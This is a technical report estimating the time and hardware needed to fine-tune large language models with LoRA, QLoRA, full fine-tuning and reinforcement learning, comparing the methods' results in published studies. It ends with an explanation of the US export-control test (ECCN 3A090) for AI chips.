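In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass takes another 4: 2 to compute the gradients of each layer's inputs, which the layers below need, and 2 to compute the gradients of the weights. Full fine-tuning therefore takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token.

LoRA does not compute weight gradients for the frozen model, so it needs 4 operations plus a small amount for the adapters. Gradient checkpointing repeats the forward pass, which adds 2 operations to either method.

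| Method | Without checkpointing | With checkpointing |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |
| LoRA | 4 | 6 |

The duration is the number of operations per parameter per token, times the active parameters, times the tokens, divided by the speed of the machine. Full fine-tuning of the running example takes 6 × 72 billion × 10 million, or 4.3 × 10¹⁸, operations. At 30 TFLOPS, this takes 144,000 seconds, or 40 hours. With 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, it takes 53 hours.

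Which of these is right depends on how the researchers calculated their TFLOPS. Yuan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the RTX 3090 at 341 tokens per second and reported a speed of 30 TFLOPS. That matches a count of 6 operations per parameter per token, but their program used checkpointing, so the card actually performed 8, or about 40 TFLOPS. If the speed is reported this way, the 40-hour estimate already includes recomputation, and adding another third would count it twice.

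LoRA reduces memory use much more than it reduces training time. With checkpointing, it takes 6 operations instead of 8, so the same card would need about 30 hours.

Counting operations per parameter leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other. Yuan and colleagues add 12LHT² operations per sequence for it, where L is the number of layers, H the width of the model and T the context length. In the running example, this adds about 7% at 4,096 tokens and 60% at 32,768. For very long texts, it exceeds the rest of the computation. On a GH200, their 7-billion-parameter model processed about 6,000 tokens per second with a context of 1,024 tokens and 600 with a context of 524,288.

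### Why sustained speed is far below the datasheet

The RTX 3090 has a nominal speed of 142 TFLOPS, nearly five times what Yuan and colleagues got from it. That figure applies when the card adds up its products in 16 bits. Training software normally adds them up in 32 bits for accuracy, and Nvidia rates the card at 71 TFLOPS for that. The RTX A6000 workstation card doesn't slow down when adding in 32 bits. Its nominal speed is only 9% higher than the 3090's, but it trained the same model nearly twice as fast.

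| GPU | Peak speed usable for training | Sustained, 14 billion parameters | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 71 TFLOPS | 30 TFLOPS | 43% |
| RTX A6000 | 155 TFLOPS | 57 TFLOPS | 37% |
| A100 | 312 TFLOPS | 122 TFLOPS | 39% |

If recomputation counts as work, the shares rise to 49–57%. The GPU loses the rest to waiting for data and to steps such as normalization, which need little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. A good offloading program keeps the waiting short. On four H100s, SlideDP ran at roughly 85–92% of the speed that Yang and colleagues projected for the computation alone.

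For a dense model and a large batch, 40% of the usable peak is a reasonable estimate. Many datasheets for newer Nvidia cards also print a figure "with sparsity", which assumes that half the weights are zero, in a fixed pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning can't use that, so the usable peak is half that figure.

Adding cards shortens the job only if the host can keep up. When Yang and colleagues went from four A800s to eight with the same total batch size, the time for a SlideDP step fell from 29.6 to 15.3 seconds. A SlideFormer step stayed near 43 seconds because SlideFormer sends more data through the shared host.

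MoE models are harder to run efficiently, because the router divides each batch among many experts. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) reports 111.5 TFLOPS on an A100 with 8 experts and a batch of 512 tokens, but only 7.8 TFLOPS with 256 experts. In the second case each expert receives about 16 tokens on average, too few to fill the GPU's multiplication units. (The paper puts it at about 2 tokens, which overlooks that each token goes to eight experts.)

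Larger batches solve much of this problem, but even professional runs stay well below the nominal speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 TFLOPS per H100 for training DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 19% of the chip's nominal 1,979 TFLOPS. For MoE models, a measured speed is therefore a much better starting point for a time estimate than the datasheet figure.

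### From measured speeds to durations

*OOM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements for MoE models. The November paper covers full fine-tuning with most of the training state in host memory. The table combines its measurements with earlier results. The two rows for the running example are calculated from sustained TFLOPS.

| Job | Hardware | Tokens per second | 10 million tokens | 100 million | 1 billion |
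|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, full | One RTX 3090 | 768 | 3.6 hours | 1.5 days | 15 days |
| 14 billion, full | One RTX 3090 | 341 | 8 hours | 3.4 days | 34 days |
| 14 billion, full | One RTX A6000 | 641 | 4.3 hours | 1.8 days | 18 days |
| 72 billion, full | One card at 30 TFLOPS | 69 | 40 hours | 17 days | 167 days |
| 72 billion, full | Four RTX 4090s at 240 TFLOPS | 556 | 5 hours | 2.1 days | 21 days |
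| 35 billion MoE, full | Four RTX 4090s | 11,600 | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours | 24 hours |
| 35 billion MoE, full | Four H100s | 47,000 | 4 minutes | 35 minutes | 6 hours |
| 122 billion MoE, full | Four H100s | 10,900 | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, LoRA | Two RTX 4090s, 48 GB each | 40 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 287 days |
| Kimi K2.5, LoRA | Two RTX 4090s | 45 | 2.6 days | 26 days | 260 days |

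The 40-hour estimate for the running example holds only if a 72-billion-parameter model runs as efficiently as a 14-billion-parameter one, and it may not. On the four RTX 4090s, SlideDP sustained about half as many TFLOPS with Qwen2.5-72B as with smaller models. A similar drop on a single card would stretch the job to about 80 hours. The 5-hour estimate for four cards already includes the drop, but it would rise to nearly 7 hours if the 240 TFLOPS include recomputation.

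The 35-billion-parameter MoE model is fast because it has only about 3 billion active parameters. Its top speeds also depend on batches of about a million tokens, so a pass through 10 million tokens would update the weights only ten times, probably too few for the model to learn much. Smaller batches are slower, but the job still takes minutes. With 384 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a step on the four RTX 4090s took 40 seconds, which gives 25 updates in 17 minutes. On the H100s, batches of 65,536 tokens took 3.8 seconds each, which gives about 150 updates in under 10 minutes.

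#### Is 40 tokens per second the limit for DeepSeek-V3?

The measurement is from 2025, when KVCache-AI trained adapters with the experts on the CPU. A step of 8,192 tokens took 203 seconds. By the team's count, the expert layers need about 56 trillion operations for every 512 tokens, and the processor performed about 18 trillion per second. The experts therefore account for about 50 of the 203 seconds. Better software on the same processor could at most quadruple the speed, to about 165 tokens per second, or 17 hours for 10 million tokens.

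KVCache-AI's software has improved since then, but the published figures don't convert into a new duration. Its April 2026 release notes give a speed 6 to 12 times that of ZeRO-Offload, but don't compare it with the speed in the earlier test. The package page lists 3.7 iterations per second for DeepSeek-V3 on four RTX 4090s, without giving the number of tokens per iteration. At 512 tokens, that would be about 1,900 tokens per second, more than ten times what the processor in the earlier test could manage. If the figure should be 3.7 seconds per iteration, the speed would be about 140 tokens per second, just under that processor's limit, and the job would take 20 hours, but this is a guess.

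The choice of method may matter more than further tuning. Yang and colleagues compared OOM with KTransformers on full fine-tuning of the 35-billion-parameter model, using the same server. KTransformers processed 659 to 803 tokens per second, and OOM was 26 to 60 times as fast. Even ZeRO-Offload was at least eight times as fast as KTransformers, whereas KVCache-AI found KTransformers to be faster. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues used batches large enough to make moving the experts to the GPUs worthwhile.

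If the four RTX 4090s could train adapters on DeepSeek-V3 as efficiently as they trained the smaller model, they would process about 1,250 tokens per second and finish 10 million tokens in a little over 2 hours. These figures are extrapolations, because OOM's tests stop at 122 billion parameters and cover only full fine-tuning. The demonstrated time is about three days, but an analyst shouldn't treat that as the hardware's limit.

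### How many tokens real jobs use

The number of tokens in a job is the number of examples, times their average length in tokens, times the number of passes through the data. Published datasets usually give only the number of examples, so most of the token counts below are estimates.

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA, general instructions | 1,000 | 750,000 |
| NekoQA-10K, a style of dialogue | 10,000 | up to 5 million |
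| Alpaca, short instructions | 52,000 | about 5 million |
| MetaMathQA, mathematics problems | 395,000 | about 80–120 million |
| OpenThoughts3, long reasoning | 1.2 million | about 6–12 billion |

The estimates assume 100 tokens per example for Alpaca, 200 to 300 for MetaMathQA and 5,000 to 10,000 for OpenThoughts3. The limit for NekoQA-10K comes from the 512-token sequences that KVCache-AI used.

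LIMA, a 2023 paper from Meta, is a good match for the running example. It fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples for 15 passes, or about 11 million tokens in total. KVCache-AI's tests used at most 20,000 examples, or 10 million tokens per pass if every example filled its sequence. Judging by these tests, ten million tokens is enough to change a model's style or teach it a narrow subject.

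Teaching a model to reason at length takes far more text. A single pass through OpenThoughts3 on four RTX 4090s would take 6 to 12 days with the 35-billion-parameter MoE model, but 4 to 8 months with the dense 72-billion-parameter one. A small selection may be enough for a narrow purpose, such as a thousand worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each, which total 10 million tokens.

### Reinforcement learning

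In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The machine needs memory and time for both writing answers and training.

#### What it adds to the memory

Programs that generate text quickly are different from training programs, and each usually loads its own copy of the model, sometimes at a different precision.

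The generating program also keeps a key-value cache, which holds attention results for all the text so far, so the model doesn't have to reprocess that text for every new token. In the running example, the cache takes 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits. A 4,096-token answer needs 1.3 GB, and generating 64 such answers at once needs 86 GB, twice as much as the 4-bit model.

Some methods also use a reference model, a copy of the original model that is used to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it. For full fine-tuning of the running example, this copy would take another 144 GB. LoRA needs no extra copy, because the program can switch off the adapters and use the frozen model. If another model scores the answers, that model needs memory too.

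#### What it adds to the time

Offloading is much less useful for generation than for training. Training can process all the tokens of an answer together because the text already exists, while generation needs a separate pass through the model for each token. Streaming the running example's 41 GB of 4-bit weights over a 16 GB/s link takes 2.6 seconds, so generating a 4,096-token answer would take nearly 3 hours. Training on the finished answer requires streaming the weights only two or three times.

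Generating many answers at once reduces the time per answer, but the cache limits how many fit on the card. Keeping the whole model in GPU memory helps far more. Three RTX 3090s can hold the 4-bit weights, and each card reads its own memory at 936 GB/s, so a single answer would take about 3 minutes. Testing a fine-tuned model also involves generating answers, so a person who can train a model by streaming may still find it slow to test.

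Smaller models avoid the problem. Qwen2.5-7B takes 5.7 GB in 4 bits, and the cache for 64 answers of 4,096 tokens takes 15 GB, so both fit on a 24 GB card. By the operation counts above, an RTX 3090 would need about 2.5 minutes per round to write the answers and 4 minutes to train adapters on them, so sixty rounds would take about 7 hours. Real software would be slower, but even at half this speed the job would finish within a day. The *QeRL* experiment described earlier fitted a 32-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB H100, also by keeping the base model in 4 bits.

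#### The Kimi K3 run

At the other extreme, LMSYS trained rank-32 adapters on Kimi K3 with 64 GB300s in 16 servers. In each round, the model generated 64 answers to mathematics problems, each up to 4,096 tokens long, and the trainer updated the adapters once. The run completed 60 rounds in 12 hours, using 768 GPU-hours for at most 15.7 million generated tokens.

The generating program peaked at about 225 of the 277 GiB on each of these GPUs, which left too little room for the trainer, so the two ran alternately. The 4-bit weights stayed on the GPUs throughout, and only the adapters moved from the trainer to the generating program after each update. The training method used no reference model.

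The amount of arithmetic does little to explain the number of GPUs. Generating 15.7 million tokens and training on them takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1,233 TFLOPS per GB300 for DeepSeek-V3, and at that speed 64 of them would finish in about 3 minutes. Generation is slower because it produces one token at a time, but LMSYS also reports 113 tokens per second for a single answer from K3. At that rate a full answer takes 36 seconds, while the average round took 12 minutes. Switching between the two programs and other overhead in new software probably account for much of the difference. The run shows that adapters on K3 can learn from reinforcement, but it is a poor guide to the fewest GPUs or the shortest time needed to train them.

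K3's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 13 of 30 problems to 23 and was still rising when the run ended. LMSYS applied the 4,096-token limit in the test as well and marked correct solutions that exceeded it as wrong, so part of the improvement may come from K3 learning to write shorter solutions.

### Repeated trials

These durations are for one run, and each further full run with a different learning rate or data mixture takes as long as the first.

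| Job | One run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, full, one RTX 3090 | 8 hours | 1.7 days | 7 days | 17 days |
| 72 billion, full, four RTX 4090s | 5 hours | 25 hours | 4 days | 10 days |
| 72 billion, full, one card at 30 TFLOPS | 40 hours | 8 days | 33 days | 83 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, LoRA, two RTX 4090s | 2.9 days | 14 days | 57 days | 143 days |
| Kimi K3, reinforcement learning, 64 GB300s | 12 hours | 2.5 days | 10 days | 25 days |

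Most trials can be much shorter than a full run. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes 22 minutes on an RTX 3090, so fifty trials of that size take about 18 hours. Developers can use them to find and remove bad data before the full run, although the best learning rate for a small model may be wrong for a large one.

Separate trials also don't need to exchange data, so ten ordinary workstations can run ten trials at once without fast links between them, provided each has enough memory for the whole job. Twenty runs of the 72-billion-parameter job would then take 80 hours instead of 33 days, but each workstation would need nearly 900 GB of host memory.

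## Checking that the cheaper method is good enough

On jobs of about the running example's size, LoRA usually gives nearly all the benefit of full fine-tuning, and storing the frozen model in 4 bits reduces that benefit only slightly. LoRA does clearly worse than full fine-tuning when someone trains on billions of tokens of new material. For multi-step procedures, the evidence conflicts.

### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

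In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning, they used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems with solutions. They searched for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, separately for each method.

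| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Instruction tuning, code | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Instruction tuning, mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The scores are the best results on a test of short Python programs and a test of school mathematics. In continued pretraining, the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning grew with the amount of data. After 20 billion tokens of code, the best adapter was only about as good as full fine-tuning after 4 billion. In instruction tuning, rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning, but the more common ranks of 16 and 64 scored only 35.8% and 41.7% on code.

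Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, is more favorable to LoRA. The company fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on general instructions and long worked reasoning, using ranks from 1 to 512. It measured loss, the model's average error in predicting the text, instead of test scores. High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner. This is compatible with the 2024 results, since Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA does worse on very large datasets. It argues that most fine-tuning jobs are much smaller.

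The broadest test since then, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), supports that view. It compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using four datasets of 5,000 examples each from business customers. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 nats in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest of the nine. (One nat per token is 1.44 bits per token.) On a 235-billion-parameter MoE model, the two methods were within 0.016 nats of each other.

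Raising the rank helped up to about 64. Rank 16, which is assumed in the running example's memory estimates, was another 0.003 to 0.006 nats worse. Using rank 64 avoids that loss but takes about 10 GB more memory.

### How much an adapter can hold

Low-rank adapters fall behind on large datasets because they run out of capacity to store information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this capacity by training adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random text has no patterns to learn, so if a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer bits, it must have stored the difference.

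The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and the amount its adapters stored was still rising when training stopped. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 80 million bits, or 10 MB.

A dataset's size in bits is harder to determine. Thinking Machines uses about 1 bit per token, which is roughly what language models need to encode ordinary training text. This is an upper estimate, because a model can learn a task without memorizing every example.

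At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-16 adapters in the running example can hold about 420 million bits in their 0.21 billion parameters. Ten million tokens contain about 10 million bits, so the adapters have about 40 times the capacity they need. For continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens, however, a rank-256 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model can hold only about 1.3 billion bits, a fifteenth of what the data contain.

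Raising the rank reduces LoRA's memory advantage. In the running example, a rank-256 adapter could hold 6.7 billion bits, but its training state would take 54 GB, more than the 4-bit model.

LoRA will probably do well when the adapter has spare capacity, but this isn't guaranteed. Biderman and colleagues' rank-64 adapter had room for about four times as many bits as their 73 million tokens of programming examples contained, yet it still did worse than full fine-tuning.

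#### Why reinforcement learning needs so little room

In supervised training, the model learns from every token of an example. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a whole answer gets a single score, which provides about 1 bit if the answer is simply right or wrong. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on that model has 3 million parameters, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning. By the same count, the Kimi K3 run supplied under 4,000 bits.

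In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training only 13 parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its score on school mathematics from 76% to 91%, while supervised training reached only 83%. They note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems before, which would make the improvement unusually easy.

Reinforcement learning can't easily teach facts that a model would not produce by itself. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes in their training data. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded.

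### Settings that can make LoRA look worse

The best learning rate for LoRA is 10 times that for full fine-tuning according to Thinking Machines, and about 33 times according to O'Neill and colleagues. Someone who reuses the settings from full fine-tuning may therefore wrongly conclude that LoRA is inadequate. In a test of classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, reported in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a better learning rate raised LoRA's score by 1.9 percentage points to 84.5%, compared with 84.1% for full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for using free software to reproduce the results in Thinking Machines' article of the same title.

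The choice of layers to adapt directly affects memory. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of trained parameters. This was also true of an MoE model, whose experts are its feed-forward layers. Tan and colleagues found that feed-forward adapters stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size in one model and over four times as much in another.

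The lowest memory estimates for MoE models assume adapters on attention layers only, so that much memory may not be enough for good results. A safer estimate includes adapters on the experts as well.

Very large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines found that a higher rank doesn't help. This could be a problem for offloading, which needs large batches to hide data transfers. But the gap between the two methods was small at 32 examples per batch, and 32 examples from that dataset of long reasoning probably contain over 100,000 tokens. That is enough to hide the transfers even when streaming Kimi K3 through an RTX 3090.

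### The dispute over multi-step procedures

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that LoRA fails at an important kind of task. They trained Qwen models of 3 and 8 billion parameters to guide customers through travel bookings, technical support and insurance claims. The procedures had 14 to 55 steps, and the right next step depended on earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and graded the conversations from 1 to 5.

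| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 3 billion | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Technical support, 8 billion | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 8 billion | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The scores measure how correctly the model carried out the procedure. GPT-4.1, a second judge, also scored full fine-tuning higher every time, but by a smaller margin. On insurance claims, it gave the rank-128 adapter 3.33 and full fine-tuning 4.17.

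The paper concludes that no setting could make LoRA work well enough, because the weight changes made by full fine-tuning are too complex for a low-rank adapter to copy. Even the best possible rank-128 copy would capture only 43–51% of them, measured by squared size. But LoRA doesn't have to copy those changes if a simpler change works as well. Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning made high-rank changes, but LoRA still matched its scores in instruction tuning.

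The training setup may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for it. They also increased a scaling factor along with the rank, which, according to Thinking Machines' analysis, makes the first updates eight times as large at rank 128 as at rank 16. That may be why the travel scores fell at higher ranks. They trained for 20 passes over the data, although the rank-32 adapter's loss on new conversations was lowest after three. The paper describes choosing the best checkpoint for full fine-tuning but not for LoRA, so the tests may have used overtrained adapters.

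Other results suggest that adapters can learn tasks with many steps. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), LoRA reached the same 128-step reasoning length as full fine-tuning, with slightly less computation but more training steps. The experiment used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and trained it once with each method. Fireworks AI used reinforcement learning to train an adapter on Kimi K3 to cross a grid one move at a time without stepping into a hole, a much simpler task than handling an insurance claim. The model succeeded about half the time at first and almost always by the end of training.

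LoRA is therefore unproven for a long branching procedure, so an analyst should also estimate the memory for full fine-tuning. For smaller models, full fine-tuning may need only modestly more memory than LoRA. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) recommends full fine-tuning with small batches and an optimizer such as Adafactor, a combination that takes about as much memory as 16-bit LoRA. The paper's test of this approach used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics.

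### What 4-bit storage costs

Rounding a model to 4 bits makes it slightly worse before any fine-tuning. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) measured the effect with bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library. Perplexity (lower is better) rose 11% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, from 13.16 to 14.67, and 6% for one with 3 billion, from 11.04 to 11.67.

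Fine-tuning seems to make up for much of this loss. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 74.7% for QLoRA and 74.8% for 16-bit LoRA, a difference within the variation between runs. The gap was larger with Llama-3.2-3B, where several 4-bit methods scored between 81.7% and 83.5%, while 16-bit LoRA scored 84.0%.

*Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) compared QLoRA with 16-bit fine-tuning on nine model and task combinations. QLoRA scored higher in four and lower in five, and the difference was never more than 1.5 points. *Encoding Invisible Causation for Bridge Diagnostic Agents* (2026) found that LoRA and QLoRA both scored 87.07% on questions about bridge damage.

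These results apply only while the adapter stays separate. When *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* merged the adapters back into 4-bit weights, the scores fell to those of the untrained model. On one test, 16-bit fine-tuning scored 57.9%, QLoRA scored 57.2% and the merged model scored zero.

Four bits is therefore a reasonable default. The evidence comes mostly from small models, but larger ones usually tolerate rounding better. For models that the developer released in 4 bits, such as Kimi K3, rounding causes no additional loss, because everyone who downloads them starts from the same rounded weights.

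### Style, skill and knowledge

Quantized fine-tuning is normally enough to change a model's style or output format. Biderman and colleagues found that even low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning in chat quality after training on a broad mixture of instructions. These jobs also tend to use small datasets, so the adapter has enough parameters to learn from them.

LoRA also usually suffices for sharpening a skill the model already has. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took four models that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning, and trained rank-32 adapters on the original models to imitate the improved ones. Training on only 100 problems brought the original models up to the same accuracy in mathematics. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model with supervised training on another model's worked reasoning.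 A rank-1 adapter achieved 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

The remaining gap can matter on hard problems. *SRPO* (2026), a method for long reasoning, reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition with a rank-128 adapter. In Morris and colleagues' tests on the same competition, a mathematics model solved 40% of the problems after full fine-tuning, but 30% after training only about 100,000 parameters. An ordinary LoRA adapter has many more parameters, so it might do better.

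Adding knowledge is harder, and the best method depends on how much there is to add. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on made-up phone numbers and altered facts. Higher-rank adapters stored more, but at every rank, recall fell once there were too many items.

Preparing the training data well raised scores substantially. Back and colleagues trained adapters on recent research papers and had another AI model grade their answers to questions about the papers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.2 after training on the original text, 5.9 after training on questions and answers about it, and 6.8 with summaries and rewritten versions added. The largest mixture was about four times as long as the original text.

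For modest amounts of text, full fine-tuning has little advantage over adapter methods such as LoRA. *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a Llama-2 model on a 300-page history book. On multiple-choice questions, LoRA scored 29.4%, full fine-tuning 30.4%, and the paper's own adapter method 39.2%. If the questions had four options, guessing would score 25%, so neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning taught the model much. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on newer material, and adapters of sufficient rank matched or slightly exceeded full training.

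For billions of tokens of new material, full fine-tuning is the better choice. Fireworks AI, which sells LoRA training, also says that full training can be worthwhile for continued pretraining or for a new language or field. People who only need a model to use particular documents may not have to fine-tune it, since they can put the relevant passages in the prompt. Back and colleagues recommend adapters to supplement this approach.

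### Using a smaller model instead

Someone short of memory could fully fine-tune a small model instead of training adapters on a large one. None of these studies compares the two options with equal resources, so the evidence is indirect.

Quantized fine-tuning of the running example needs 45 GB before activations. The same memory would be enough for full fine-tuning of about 4 billion parameters with ordinary Adam, 8 billion with FlashAdamW and gradient release, or 11 billion with Adafactor. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss fell steadily with model size on all four datasets, while using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning raised it by only a few thousandths of a nat. This suggests that the 72-billion-parameter model with adapters would do better than any of these smaller models. However, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about a seventh of the arithmetic per token, so the user can try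 more datasets and settings in the same time.

KVCache-AI trained adapters on DeepSeek models with 14 and 671 billion parameters. After training on a particular translation style, the two models scored almost the same, 11.2 and 11.5, on a standard measure of word overlap with reference texts. On multiple-choice questions about medicine in Africa, the small model scored 48% and the large one 79%. A small model may therefore be enough for style but not for work that draws on broad knowledge.

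These tests are too limited to settle whether the cheaper method is good enough. KVCache-AI makes the software it was testing, and it acknowledges that each test used a single small dataset and that it didn't repeat the runs. It also had no full fine-tuning results to compare with. Before training, the small model got only 6% of the medical questions right, far below what guessing should achieve, so much of its improvement may have come from learning to answer in the expected format.

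Small models may be better suited to fixed procedures. Dennis and colleagues fully fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 4.47 out of 5 on insurance claims. They also cite a companion study in which small models trained this way nearly matched the quality of frontier models on such procedures, at about a hundredth of the cost of more elaborate agent systems.

### How to tell that training has failed

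A falling training loss doesn't show that the cheaper method is good enough, because a model can memorize its examples without getting better at the task. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes through the data, loss on new examples began to rise, the quality of the answers stopped improving and the model became worse at following general instructions. Adding examples didn't raise this limit.

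Even on new examples, lower loss does not always mean that a model does the task better. In Dennis and colleagues' travel test, the rank-32 adapter reached a loss of 0.81, against 0.89 for full fine-tuning, but was much worse at following the procedure. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss was a good guide for comparing runs with the same model, data and method, but not for comparing model families. The most reliable check is to have the model do the task on cases it has not seen.

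Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the task. When Biderman and colleagues trained a model on programming questions, it averaged 41.4% on tests of common sense and school science after full fine-tuning and 50.9% with a rank-64 LoRA adapter. LoRA doesn't always prevent this damage. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found a substantial loss of earlier abilities with ordinary LoRA, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning if the learning rate is too high. Running the same general tests before and after training will reveal the damage, although someone with one narrow purpose may not care about it.

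Reinforcement learning can fail more suddenly. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), performance collapsed when the adapter's rank was high enough, though Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse. The paper attributes the difference to a combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and other settings.

A failed run is weak evidence that a job needs better hardware, because the learning rate may have been too high. At the highest rate O'Neill and colleagues tried, adapters on Llama-3.1-8B did no better than the model without fine-tuning in 16 runs. The same model trained normally on the same data at a third of that rate.

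## Deciding which chips are export-controlled

Whether a chip is export-controlled depends on its peak speed, die area and intended market, not its memory capacity. The RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 both have 24 GB of memory, but only the 4090 falls under ECCN 3A090. Some cards with 48 or 72 GB are therefore below the control threshold, though several of the best fine-tuning demonstrations ran on controlled chips.

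### The legal test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, set the present limits in October 2023. It replaced its first limits, from 2022, after learning that some chips outside them were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips they covered. The definitions below come from the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints them.

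The first step is to compute the total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second. Datasheets already count each of these as two operations, so TPP is the datasheet's TFLOPS or TOPS times the number of bits. In the rule's example, 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 600 TOPS at 8 bits both give 4,800.

If a chip's TPP differs by precision, the highest value counts. The speed used is the theoretical peak for dense arithmetic, so figures "with sparsity" don't apply. TPP is added up across all the processing units on one chip but not across separate chips, so four RTX 3090s in one computer count as 2,272 each rather than 9,088 together.

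The second step is to divide the TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres, which gives the performance density. Only logic dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors count towards the area, and every recent GPU has such dies. This step covers small, efficient chips that a datacenter could buy in larger numbers instead of a few big ones.

The limits are:

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
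|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The third step is to check whether the maker designs or markets the chip for datacenters. If it doesn't, and the TPP is under 4,800, Note 2 to the entry excludes the chip from both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The analyst can therefore assess a gaming or workstation card by its TPP alone, without calculating density. A chip with a TPP under 1,600 is outside both parts, whoever buys it.

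#### Does this text still apply?

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the rules around the entry, including those on remote access to large foreign data centers. Neither the Bureau's summary nor the list of changes in the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions a change to the TPP limits, the density limits or Note 2, so all three very probably still apply. Anyone advising on a shipment should still read the current entry.

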